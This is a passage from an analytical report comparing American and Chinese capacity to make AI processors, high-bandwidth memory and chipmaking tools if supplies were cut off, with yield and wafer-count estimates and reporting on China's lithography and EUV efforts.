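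Several companies are trying to fill this gap. TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, and *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (Electronics360, 2026) reports that two such plants should be working by 2028. *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026) describes an agreement between TSMC and the American packaging company Amkor to jointly expand capacity in the state. NVIDIA is paying Amkor $1.5 billion in advance for packaging and testing there, as *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. Amkor has said that its new Arizona campus will start production in early 2028.

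Until then the main American option is Intel, which has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico. Intel offers to package dies from other foundries, but NVIDIA would have to redesign the package and test it again, and the plant's volume is far below TSMC's. TSMC is also still adding most of its new packaging capacity in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the small city of Taibao is turning from sugarcane fields into one of the world's largest packaging centres. The American share could therefore stay small even after the Arizona plants open.

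China is in a better position for packaging. Its large packaging companies already join Huawei's logic dies to memory in China. Their methods lag behind TSMC's, but a Chinese processor does not have to leave the country to be packaged.

### China's 7nm without EUV

Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC has to print fine patterns with DUV light. It uses multiple patterning, which splits one dense pattern into several coarser ones and prints or etches them in turn. Each extra pass takes machine time, so the plant produces fewer wafers, and each pass could also misalign the layers. Both problems get worse at each smaller node.

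SMIC has pushed this approach further than many people expected. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports on a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's newest process, N+3. The chip's closest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart from centre to centre, tighter than on Intel's 18A. But SMIC fits 38% fewer transistors into the same area, because density also depends on the shape of the transistors and the layout of the circuits. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) finds that the chip also uses noticeably more energy than its foreign rivals.

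This progress supports the argument in Yu's *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (2026), at least for the quality of individual chips, but China's production capacity is small. Goujon and colleagues calculate that TSMC's capacity below 7nm is more than 11 times the 7nm capacity of SMIC and Huawei combined, and they put China's share of world capacity at 7nm and below at 7%. SMIC has little room to produce more from its existing plants, since it was using 93.7% of its capacity across all processes in the second quarter of 2026, according to James's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026).

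### How many Ascend processors could China make?

Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could make enough logic dies for about 1.2 million Ascend processors in 2027 on their most pessimistic assumptions, and for more than 6 million on their most favourable ones. A fivefold range is wide enough to need explaining. The number of processors is

*N* = *W* × *s* × *d* × *y* / *k*

where *W* is the number of 7nm wafers a year, *s* the share of them that goes to AI processors, *d* the number of dies on a wafer, *y* the yield and *k* the number of logic dies in each processor.

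The low estimate assumes that 25% of the wafers go to AI, while the high estimate assumes 50% and a yield of 50%. Doubling the share doubles the output, which leaves a factor of 2.5 between the two estimates to explain. If both use the same number of wafers, that factor must come from yield, so the low estimate's yield is about 20%.

The number of wafers follows from the size of the die. Huawei's recent Ascend dies measure roughly 665 square millimetres, and the 910C processor uses two of them. For a wafer of radius *R* and a die of area *A*, a standard approximation for the number of whole dies is

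*d* ≈ π*R*² / *A* − 2π*R* / √(2*A*)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A standard wafer has a radius of 150 millimetres, so *d* is about 106 − 26 = 80. The high estimate then works out as

600,000 × 0.5 × 80 × 0.5 / 2 = 6 million

and the low one as

600,000 × 0.25 × 80 × 0.2 / 2 = 1.2 million

Both need 600,000 wafers a year, or 50,000 a month. The die size, wafer count and 20% yield are reconstructions, not Rhodium's own figures. A smaller die or a single-die processor would reduce the wafer count but would not change the ratio between the two estimates.

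The formula also gives the cases in between. It also covers a case that Goujon and colleagues do not consider, in which every 7nm wafer is used for AI processors. The figures are in millions of processors.

| Yield | 25% of wafers | 50% of wafers | All wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |

Yield thus has a slightly larger influence than the share of wafers that goes to AI processors. More importantly, a government can change that share by decree, but not the yield. Almost all of China's 7nm wafers go either to AI processors or to Huawei's phones, and a country in the middle of a growth explosion would presumably give up new phones.

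Yield is a particular problem for AI processors because the dies are so large. If defects fall at random on the wafer with an average density *D*, the chance that a die of area *A* escapes them all is

*y* = *e*^(−*AD*)

A 20% yield on a die of 6.65 square centimetres implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. On the same line, a phone processor of 1.3 square centimetres would have a yield of about 73%, so SMIC can make phone chips profitably while throwing away most of its AI dies. To reach a 50% yield on the AI die, it would have to cut defects to about 0.10 per square centimetre. This calculation exaggerates the losses, because real defects cluster and designers build in spare circuits so that a die with a flaw can still be sold. But it explains why a modest improvement in the production line can more than double the output of AI processors.

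Six million Ascend 910C processors would be close in number to NVIDIA's 2025 shipments, but would have only as much computing power as roughly 2 million Blackwell processors, because each has about a third of a Blackwell's power. Newer Ascend designs will be more powerful. The estimates count only logic dies, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory could keep the number of finished processors well below the estimates.

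### Legacy chips

China's position is much stronger in legacy chips, which make up nearly 90% of chips sold worldwide by number. Goujon and colleagues put China's share of world legacy production at 40% in 2025, up from 32% in 2023 and about 17% in 2015. They expect it to reach about half by the end of the decade. Chinese firms are investing most heavily at 28nm, a cheap and long-lived node that carmakers and industrial firms use for controllers and wireless chips.

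If Chinese factories used half of the world's legacy chips, a 40% share of production would cover 80% of their needs. Many of those chips go into cars and appliances for export, so domestic needs are smaller, and China may already make nearly all it needs of the simpler types. Chinese foundries do have a home market. SMIC earned 90.8% of its revenue from Chinese customers in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*). Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, accepts that these plants can run full and make money, but points out that this is little evidence of self-sufficiency in lithography, high-end measuring equipment or the leading edge, where China's gaps are most serious.

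The United States has a smaller base in legacy chips, which Texas Instruments, GlobalFoundries and several others make in American plants. The country has around a tenth of the world's total chipmaking capacity. That is probably not enough for its cars, appliances and weapons, many of which contain imported chips.

Humanoid robots would need only a small share of the world's chips. Each might use about 1,000 simple chips, according to Goujon and colleagues, so the 500,000 humanoids a year that the world's reducer makers could support would need 500 million. The industry sells about a trillion chips of all kinds each year, and a tenth of those would be enough for 100 million humanoids, if the rest of the economy could do without them. The harder problem is supplying every type of chip a robot needs. A motor controller cannot replace a position sensor, so a country can have plenty of legacy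 chips overall and still have no domestic maker of a particular part.

### Renting computing power abroad

Chinese AI companies have made up for some of the chip shortage at home by using chips in other countries. Goujon and colleagues write that rented foreign computing power and smuggled chips partly offset American controls, and that Alibaba and ByteDance are investing heavily in data centres outside China. Export rules had mostly dealt with where a chip went, so a Chinese company could use an NVIDIA processor over the internet if the chip stayed in a data centre in Southeast Asia.

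A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. Advanced AI chips now need a licence if the data centre that houses them supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If that is right, much of the work behind China's leading models is done on computers that China would lose in a cut-off.

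Even with rented chips, Chinese developers are short of computing power. Goujon and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters (the internal numbers a model uses for each step of its work), while Chinese developers could manage only tens of billions. Measures of China's AI strength based on its models partly reflect foreign hardware, so China's high score for AI models in the Rhodium index is a poor guide to what it could train alone.

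### The day after a cut-off

On the first day, both countries would still have their installed processors, which matter more for the software loop than manufacturing does. Goujon and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the United States had 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025 and China had 15%. American companies spent ten times as much on data centres as Chinese ones during 2025, so the ratio has probably grown.

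China could keep designing, making and packaging new AI processors for as long as it had memory to put in them and its foreign machines kept working. The government could divert wafers from phones to AI processors within months. Chinese designers would lose updates to their American software, but the copies they have would still work for the 7nm process they already know.

The United States would immediately stop receiving NVIDIA's current processors, and any wafers waiting in Taiwan would be lost. Intel could continue to make and package its own server chips. The Phoenix plant could continue to make Blackwell dies, though it too relies on imported machines and materials. The dies would pile up until somebody in the country could package them in large numbers, which could take a year or two, depending on how far along the Arizona packaging plants were and how much packaging Intel could do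 in the meantime.

At 20,000 wafers a month and 21 processors a wafer, the Phoenix plant could supply silicon for about 5 million Blackwell processors a year, equal in computing power to some 15 million Ascend 910Cs. That is more than China could make even if it gave every 7nm wafer to AI and reached a 50% yield. Although China would start with the more complete production line, the United States would produce more computing power as soon as it could package this one plant's dies and supply memory for them.

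## Who can make the memory that AI processors need?

Processor dies are of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold about 85% of the HBM market, and the American company Micron has the other 15%, according to Goujon and colleagues. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) puts Micron's share slightly higher, at 18% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Micron makes its HBM in Asia, so almost none is currently made in the United States.

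### Why a processor needs memory beside it

AI processors calculate far faster than ordinary memory can deliver numbers to them. A language model generates text one word fragment at a time, and for each fragment the processor must read all of the model's active parameters, which are far too large to fit on the processor itself. If a model has 100 billion active parameters of one byte each, the processor must read 100 gigabytes for every fragment.

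A stack of HBM3E, the generation that now brings in most HBM revenue, supplies about 1.2 terabytes a second, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). The eight stacks in a Blackwell processor could deliver a 100-gigabyte model 96 times a second. An ordinary server memory module supplies around 50 gigabytes a second and would take two seconds to deliver it once. Data centres answer many users with each pass through the model, but that helps slow and fast memory alike.

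A few designers do without HBM. The American company Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory built into it, so the model in this example would fill three wafers. The 21 Blackwells from one wafer have about 4,000 gigabytes of HBM between them. Processors like Cerebras's could be a stopgap if supplies were cut off, but they use a lot of scarce silicon.

### How memory makers build a stack

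High-bandwidth memory (HBM) starts as DRAM, computers' ordinary working memory. The manufacturer prints DRAM dies on a wafer, then etches thousands of holes into each die and fills them with metal so that signals can pass between stacked dies. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, uses about 3,000 of these vertical connections per die. Grinding machines then thin the wafer to a few hundredths of a millimetre. Assemblers stack the dies that work, usually eight or twelve high, on a base die that passes data to and from the processor.

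The layers are hard to bond because thin dies crack and warp when heated. SK Hynix melts the solder between all the layers at once and then fills the gaps with resin. DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* reports that CXMT has chosen the same method. One bad bond can ruin a stack, so taller stacks fail more often. If 70% of eight-layer stacks survive, each layer has about a 95.6% chance of bonding properly, and at that rate 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive.

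*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) assumes that only 35% of CXMT's HBM dies work when they come off the wafer and that 70% of stacks then survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. These figures suggest that making the dies is a bigger obstacle for CXMT than stacking them, although the paper regards stacking as the main one. The dies are probably harder for China to improve, because they are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and have to meet stricter requirements, and because export controls restrict wafer-making tools more than assembly tools.

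HBM also uses a lot of factory capacity. According to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), a wafer of HBM holds about a third as many bits as a wafer of DDR5, the current standard for computer memory. The gap widens with each new generation of HBM.

### Micron's American and Asian plants

Micron has its headquarters and main research centre in Boise, Idaho, but makes its best memory abroad. DRAM makers label recent generations 1z, 1-alpha, 1-beta and 1-gamma, from oldest to newest. Micron said in its *MU Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that it was making 1-gamma DRAM in Taiwan and had installed an EUV machine in Japan to make it there too. All leading-edge DRAM production takes place outside the United States, according to the government announcement *President Trump Secures $200B Investment from Micron Technology for Memory Chip Manufacturing*.

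| Micron site | Product | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Leading-edge DRAM | In production |
| Hiroshima, Japan | Leading-edge DRAM | In production and expanding |
| Singapore | Flash memory, HBM packaging | HBM packaging to add significant supply in 2027 |
| Manassas, Virginia | 1-alpha DRAM for long-lived products | Customer-ready output due by the end of 2026 |
| Boise, Idaho, first plant | Leading-edge DRAM | First wafers due in mid-2027 |
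| Boise, Idaho, second plant | Leading-edge DRAM | First wafers due in late 2028 |
| Clay, New York | Leading-edge DRAM | Under construction, supply due from 2030 |

Micron (2026) announced in May that its Virginia plant makes the most advanced memory ever produced in the United States. The plant makes DDR4 and low-power chips for cars, weapons, medical devices and industrial equipment. These chips would be valuable to a country building robots, but they can't replace HBM.

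Micron (2026) said in July that it would spend more than $250 billion in the United States by 2035 and that it eventually wants to make 40% of its DRAM there. In December 2025, the company moved the date for its first Idaho plant from the second half of 2027 to the middle of that year, and it repeated the new date in July 2026.

Making memory wafers in the United States will not immediately give the country a domestic supply of finished HBM, however. Micron plans to bring HBM packaging to the United States only after it completes its second Idaho plant, so 2029 is a reasonable guess for the first significant output. Until then, any HBM dies made in Idaho would have to go to Asia for stacking, much as Blackwell dies made in Phoenix go to Taiwan for packaging.

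SK Hynix may start packaging HBM in the United States sooner. In 2024 it announced a $3.87 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, to stack and package HBM, with production planned for the second half of 2028. The plant will not make DRAM, and SK Hynix intends to supply it with dies from South Korea. If those shipments were cut off, the plant would be idle unless Micron could supply dies that suited its equipment, which would require the two rivals to redesign their products to be compatible.

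### CXMT's rise

CXMT began in 2016 as a project of the city of Hefei. It took much of its technology from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. According to Wang and colleagues, CXMT licensed Qimonda patents, obtained what it says were about 2.8 terabytes of technical documents, and recruited engineers from Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. It first made an annual profit in 2025, by which time it had accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan. Even with long-term state funding and extensive foreign know-how, China took nearly a decade to enter the DRAM industry.

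CXMT's share of world DRAM capacity has risen from 10% to more than 16% since 2024, according to Goujon and colleagues. Wang and colleagues expect the company to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000. But CXMT gets fewer bits from each wafer than its rivals, and its share of the world's DRAM bits was only 9% in 2025.

CXMT's revenue has grown even faster. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, reports third-quarter sales of 118.71 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), up 613% from a year earlier. This growth reflects the worldwide memory shortage more than CXMT's technology. In the first quarter of 2026, the company shipped 11% more bits than in the previous quarter, while its average price rose by 57%. Its cost per bit for DDR5 was still over 30% higher than that of the three market leaders, but its profits give it money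 to expand.

If China were cut off, it would also keep a large South Korean plant. By most accounts, SK Hynix makes a third or more of its DRAM in Wuxi, near Shanghai. A third of SK Hynix's capacity would be about 200,000 wafers a month, more than half of CXMT's capacity. Chinese engineers would struggle to run the plant without Korean support, and it has no EUV machines for the newest generations of DRAM, but it would still add considerably to China's supply of ordinary memory.

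### Is Chinese HBM in mass production?

CXMT's HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, does not seem to have reached mass production. DIGITIMES reported that the company had delivered samples to Huawei by October 2025 and planned volume production for 2026. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, citing Korean press reports, later described the memory as still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production that year. In June Wang and colleagues thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3, because customers wanted something more competitive for 2027.

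In October 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Reuters' sources expected limited production to begin by the end of the year. They put the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and one said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, are testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027, according to The Investor. CXMT has not confirmed any of this.

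Huawei is a less certain customer. Its Ascend 950 processors use two types of memory that it designed itself, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* notes. A proprietary design still needs DRAM dies, and Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to have custom HBM faster than the industry standard.

For now, Chinese processors depend heavily on foreign memory. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled it, and some still arrives indirectly. Wang and colleagues describe intermediaries that ship HBM into China inside partly assembled modules. Chinese firms then remove the memory and mount it on their own processors. Reuters reports that memory from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

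### Flash memory

China is in a better position in flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Data centres use it to store models and training data, and robots and phones need it too, but it is much too slow to replace HBM. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), based in Wuhan, had 13% of the world market in the first quarter of 2026, according to Goujon and colleagues, and depends less on foreign tools than CXMT does. Samsung and SK Hynix also have large flash plants in China. American companies own much of the industry but manufacture mainly in Asia, Micron in Singapore and SanDisk in Japan, so without imports the United States would have to rely on its stocks.

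### How many processors could home-made HBM equip?

No one publishes this number for either country, but one can estimate it from wafer capacity and yield:

*N* = *W* × *d* × *y* / (*h* × *k*)

Here *W* is the number of wafers a year that go to HBM, *d* the number of DRAM dies on a wafer, *y* the overall yield, *h* the number of layers in a stack and *k* the number of stacks in a processor. An HBM die measures roughly 120 square millimetres, so about 500 fit on a wafer. Huawei's Ascend 910C has eight stacks, so with eight layers in each it needs 64 good dies.

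Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to devote about 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027, which gives an average of 42,500 for the year. With a 25% yield, the result for 2027 is

510,000 × 500 × 0.25 / 64 ≈ 1 million processors

The low case below assumes that capacity does not grow during 2027 and that yield is at the bottom of Reuters' range. The high case assumes that yield is at the top of that range and that CXMT is converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM. The 20% figure comes from Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*, which cites the Korean newspaper ET News.

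| Case for China in 2027 | HBM wafers a month | Yield | Ascend 910C equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30,000 | 20% | 0.6 million |
| Middle | 42,500 | 25% | 1.0 million |
| High | 77,000 | 30% | 2.2 million |

The true figure could fall outside this range. The wafer forecasts date from June, and CXMT was only preparing for limited production in late October, so it may start 2027 well below 30,000 wafers a month. Its share prospectus also mentions no HBM project. But a newer processor with six larger stacks would need a quarter fewer dies than the 910C.

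The middle estimate is below even the lowest estimate for China's logic dies, 1.2 million sets in 2027, so memory would probably limit Chinese output. Zhang cites figures from the research firm IDC implying that Huawei and four other Chinese suppliers shipped about 940,000 AI processors in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the middle estimate of domestic HBM would cover about half of what Chinese designers already use.

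If the Chinese government ordered CXMT to use all its wafers for HBM, the company could in theory make enough for about 9 million processors a year at the same yield. In practice, CXMT would need many more machines to etch vertical connections, thin wafers and bond stacks, and China would lose its main domestic source of memory for servers, phones and robots.

The corresponding American figure is close to zero and will probably stay there until at least late 2028, but it could then rise quickly. NVIDIA's GB300 uses eight memory stacks of twelve layers each, or 96 dies per processor. If Micron matched SK Hynix's 70% yield, every 10,000 wafers a month would supply about 440,000 processors a year. Because a Blackwell has about three times the computing power of an Ascend 910C, roughly 8,000 wafers a month would support as much computing power as the middle estimate for China in 2027. Supplying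 all 5 million processors a year that the Phoenix plant could make would take about 114,000 wafers a month, or about 30% of Micron's current worldwide DRAM capacity.

All of this assumes that Micron finishes its plants, and the Idaho site still needs imported machines. If the cut-off came before then, Micron's Virginia site might be the best place to start making HBM. Its 1-alpha process is a generation ahead of the 1z-class process that CXMT uses for most of its DRAM, so in principle it should be able to make HBM dies at least as good as China's. Micron would have to design an HBM die for that process and build a stacking line, which would probably take two years or more even with its experienced engineers in Boise. Meanwhile the United States would have few HBM stacks in reserve, since memory makers normally send them straight to packaging plants in Asia.

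## Who can build the machines that make chips?

The plants that Micron, TSMC and CXMT are building will need thousands of machines, and no country makes every type. The United States has several of the world's largest toolmakers but no company that builds leading-edge lithography machines. China has suppliers for every main type of tool except EUV lithography machines, but most trail their foreign rivals, and lithography is China's weakest area.

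### The tools in a chip plant

A wafer passes through the same few operations hundreds of times. Deposition tools coat it with a thin film. Coating machines spread a light-sensitive liquid called resist on top, and a lithography machine, or scanner, prints a pattern in the resist. Etching tools then cut the pattern into the film. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. Inspection tools look for defects and measure whether each layer lines up with the one below.

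American companies lead or share the lead in most of these. Applied Materials and Lam Research are among the largest makers of deposition and etching tools, alongside Japan's Tokyo Electron, and KLA dominates inspection. Applied Materials and Axcelis, which both build ion implanters in Massachusetts, make most of the world's supply. The Chinese shares in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, which cites China's semiconductor industry association.

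| Tool type | Main American producers | Main Chinese producers | Chinese share in Chinese plants, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | None | None, one prototype | None |
| Other lithography | None at the leading edge | SMEE and Aishengna, in small numbers | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |
| Etching | Lam, Applied Materials | AMEC, Naura | Over 40% |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam | Naura, Piotech | Over 40% |
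| Inspection | KLA, Applied Materials | Several small firms | 25% |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Kingstone, mostly for older chips | – |

The American column is based on company ownership, and production within the United States is smaller. Lam's largest factory is in Malaysia, and Applied Materials builds tools in Singapore as well as Texas. The United States also depends on Japan's Tokyo Electron for nearly all its resist-coating machines. Replacing these would be inconvenient, but they are far simpler than a lithography scanner.

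### How an EUV machine works

The narrowest line that a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly

*d* = *kλ* / NA

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and *k* depends on the process and is rarely below about 0.28. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. They are called immersion machines, and their limit is about 40 nanometres. Standard EUV machines have an NA of only 0.33, but their wavelength is 13.5 nanometres, so their limit is about 11. SMIC's tightest wires are about 16 nanometres wide, which is why it needs multiple patterning.

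EUV light is hard to make. Inside the machine, a generator releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet and a stronger one turns it into plasma, which gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light, so at most about 2% (0.7¹¹) remains after eleven reflections. The source therefore has to be very powerful for the machine to print wafers at a useful speed.

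AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* counts more than 100,000 components in each of ASML's EUV machines and 5,100 suppliers in the company's network. Three of the hardest parts come from two countries:

- **Light source.** Cymer, a company in San Diego that ASML bought in 2013, develops and builds it.
- **Laser.** The German company Trumpf makes the laser that hits the tin.
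- **Mirrors.** Carl Zeiss SMT, also German, makes the optics. It supplies EUV parts only to ASML, which owns 24.9% of it.

ASML assembles the machines in the Netherlands, which could not build one without American light sources and German lasers and mirrors. The United States could not build one alone either. It would still have ASML's light-source plant in San Diego and another ASML plant in Connecticut, which makes scanner modules and once belonged to Silicon Valley Group, the last big American scanner maker. But it would lack the laser, the mirrors and the experience of making the whole machine work.

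Two American start-ups are trying other methods. xLight wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator and pipe it into ASML's scanners, so the United States would still need scanners even if xLight succeeded. Substrate is trying to build a complete system that uses X-rays. The AI Futures Project advises heavy scepticism about all such alternatives, because a working light source is a long way from a commercial machine.

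### Is a third of China's equipment Chinese?

In 2025, Chinese tools made up about 23% of what Chinese chipmakers spent on new equipment and 35% of installed machines, according to 이 (2026) in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews. Tom's Hardware applies the 35% to purchases, which makes China's toolmakers look stronger than they are. The 23% figure fits the estimate by Goujon and colleagues that foreign suppliers still have about three quarters of the Chinese market.

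The gap arises because the most expensive machines are foreign. If *n* is the Chinese share of machines and *v* the Chinese share of their value, the average price of a Chinese machine relative to a foreign one is

(*v* / *n*) ÷ ((1 − *v*) / (1 − *n*))

With *v* at 0.23 and *n* at 0.35, this comes to 0.55, so the average Chinese tool would cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one.

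This calculation works only if both figures cover the same machines. 이 describes the 35% as the Chinese share of all machines already in the plants, but that is difficult to reconcile with its rise from 25% a year earlier. If chipmakers had added 20% to their stock of machines during the year, 85% of the additions would have had to be Chinese. The figure more likely covers only machines installed during 2025, which also fits the wording of Wang's *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (2026).

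The figures show that Chinese companies are learning to make more of the steps work in real production, but neither measures how many chips a plant could make with Chinese machines alone. If 35% of a plant's machines are Chinese, the plant could not make 35% of its chips using only those machines, because every wafer needs all the steps.

The flash-memory maker YMTC has gone furthest in using Chinese tools. They already make up more than half of its equipment, and Wang's *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (2026) reports that it wants to raise the share to as much as 70% in its fourth factory. Flash makers increase storage capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which takes a lot of deposition and etching but less demanding lithography than the logic chips SMIC makes, so SMIC would find 70% much harder to reach.

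Naura is the strongest Chinese toolmaker and sells almost every type of tool except scanners. Its revenue rose from 6 billion yuan in 2020 to 27 billion (about $4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025. Goujon and colleagues find that by the end of 2025 it had overtaken Tokyo Electron and KLA in sales of non-lithography tools within China. But KLA sells around $12 billion of equipment and services a year, so Tom's Hardware's ranking of Naura as fifth in the world, ahead of KLA, is doubtful.

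China's toolmakers seem likely to keep growing. Sales by the five largest grew at an average annualised rate of 36% in the seven quarters after mid-2024, while the top five foreign firms' sales in China shrank by 3%. Since the end of 2025, the government has required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Even so, in March 2026 a group of industry leaders, including the heads of Naura and YMTC, called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

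### China's first immersion scanners

*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) identified the state-owned Shanghai company Aishengna as the maker of China's first production immersion machines. Aishengna has absorbed engineers from two older efforts, SMEE and the Huawei-linked start-up Yuliangsheng, and plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (Tom's Hardware) reports that ASML ships about 130 a year and intends to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027.

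The first machines are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing. They reportedly print 28nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7nm with multiple patterning. Nobody has published their speed or how accurately they align one layer with the next. The design resembles a machine that ASML introduced in 2008. ASML's best immersion scanner now handles 330 wafers an hour and aligns layers to within 2.5 nanometres.

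Even five or 20 machines could support a fair amount of production if they worked well. If each ran 70% of the time at 165 wafers an hour, half the speed of ASML's best, it would make about 83,000 exposures a month. A 7nm wafer made without EUV takes roughly 40 immersion exposures, so one machine could support about 2,000 wafers a month. The 25 machines planned by the end of 2027 could then support about 50,000 wafers a month, as much as the entire 7nm capacity implied by Rhodium's estimates for Ascend output.

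Quality is therefore a bigger obstacle than quantity. A machine that prints one 28nm layer well may align too poorly for a 7nm layer that takes four passes. JP Morgan analysts quoted by Potkin similarly said that yield, alignment and reliability over thousands of wafers matter more than producing a handful of tools. Forecasts differ widely as a result. The AI Futures Project expects Chinese immersion machines to make 7nm chips on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. UBS analysts, cited in The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, expect high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines within two to five years, a less demanding milestone than commercial 7nm production.

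Aishengna's machines also contain critical parts from Japan, so a complete cut-off would stop production until Chinese suppliers could make replacements. Delays by these suppliers have already limited output to about five machines this year.

In November 2026, SMEE said that more than 90% of the key components in its wafer-production scanners were Chinese and that the equipment was moving into volume production (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). But the most advanced scanner SMEE was known to ship by August was a 90nm machine, and the AI Futures Project finds that chipmakers have hardly bought it. A count of components also gives a cheap bracket the same weight as a lens, and the remaining components could include a part that nobody in China can make.

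### Chinese EUV

China has an EUV prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, which Reuters revealed in December 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 3,000 researchers work on the programme, which Huawei coordinates. Engineers built the machine partly from components salvaged from old ASML machines and components that middlemen bought second-hand. A team of about 100 recent graduates disassembles foreign parts to learn how to copy them. By August 2026 the machine had produced EUV light but no working chips. The news since then has been about light sources. The government wants chips from the machine by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

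The Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed the latest of these light sources in October 2026, a prototype with an output of just over 15 watts. The company says that 90% of the prototype's components are Chinese and that bringing it to market will take another three to five years, according to *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* (Tom's Hardware). A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts by another method. *ASML reveals breakthrough in EUV light source* (gmt8press, 2026) reports that the light sources in ASML's production machines produce about 600 watts and that its engineers in San Diego have demonstrated a stable 1,000.

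A scanner's speed depends largely on the power of its light source. ASML expects its stronger source to let customers print about 330 wafers an hour by 2030, 50% more than now, according to TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output 50%* (2026). If speed fell in proportion to power, the same machine with a 15-watt source would print about five wafers an hour. That is enough for experiments, but a factory would need more than 40 such machines to match one of ASML's current ones. A scanner also needs mirrors, moving stages and measuring systems that are at least as hard to make as the source.

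Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China's announcements of EUV progress may be meant to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. In Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026), Ahn points out that the South Korean company Esol has also built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, and that this means little for commercial production. Ahn has a point, but a government preparing to be cut off might accept machines that no commercial chipmaker would buy.

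### Running a machine without its maker

Chipmaking machines need continued servicing after they are sold. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers permanently at their customers' plants to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and update software. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* cites experts who believe that advanced tools in China would stop working within a year without this help.

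ChinaTalk itself doubts that production would halt so quickly. Most of the service engineers in China are Chinese and could keep doing the same work for a new employer. Unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many parts, and Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply replacement lasers for DUV machines. Chinese chipmakers have also been keeping older ASML scanners running with third-party engineers and grey-market components.

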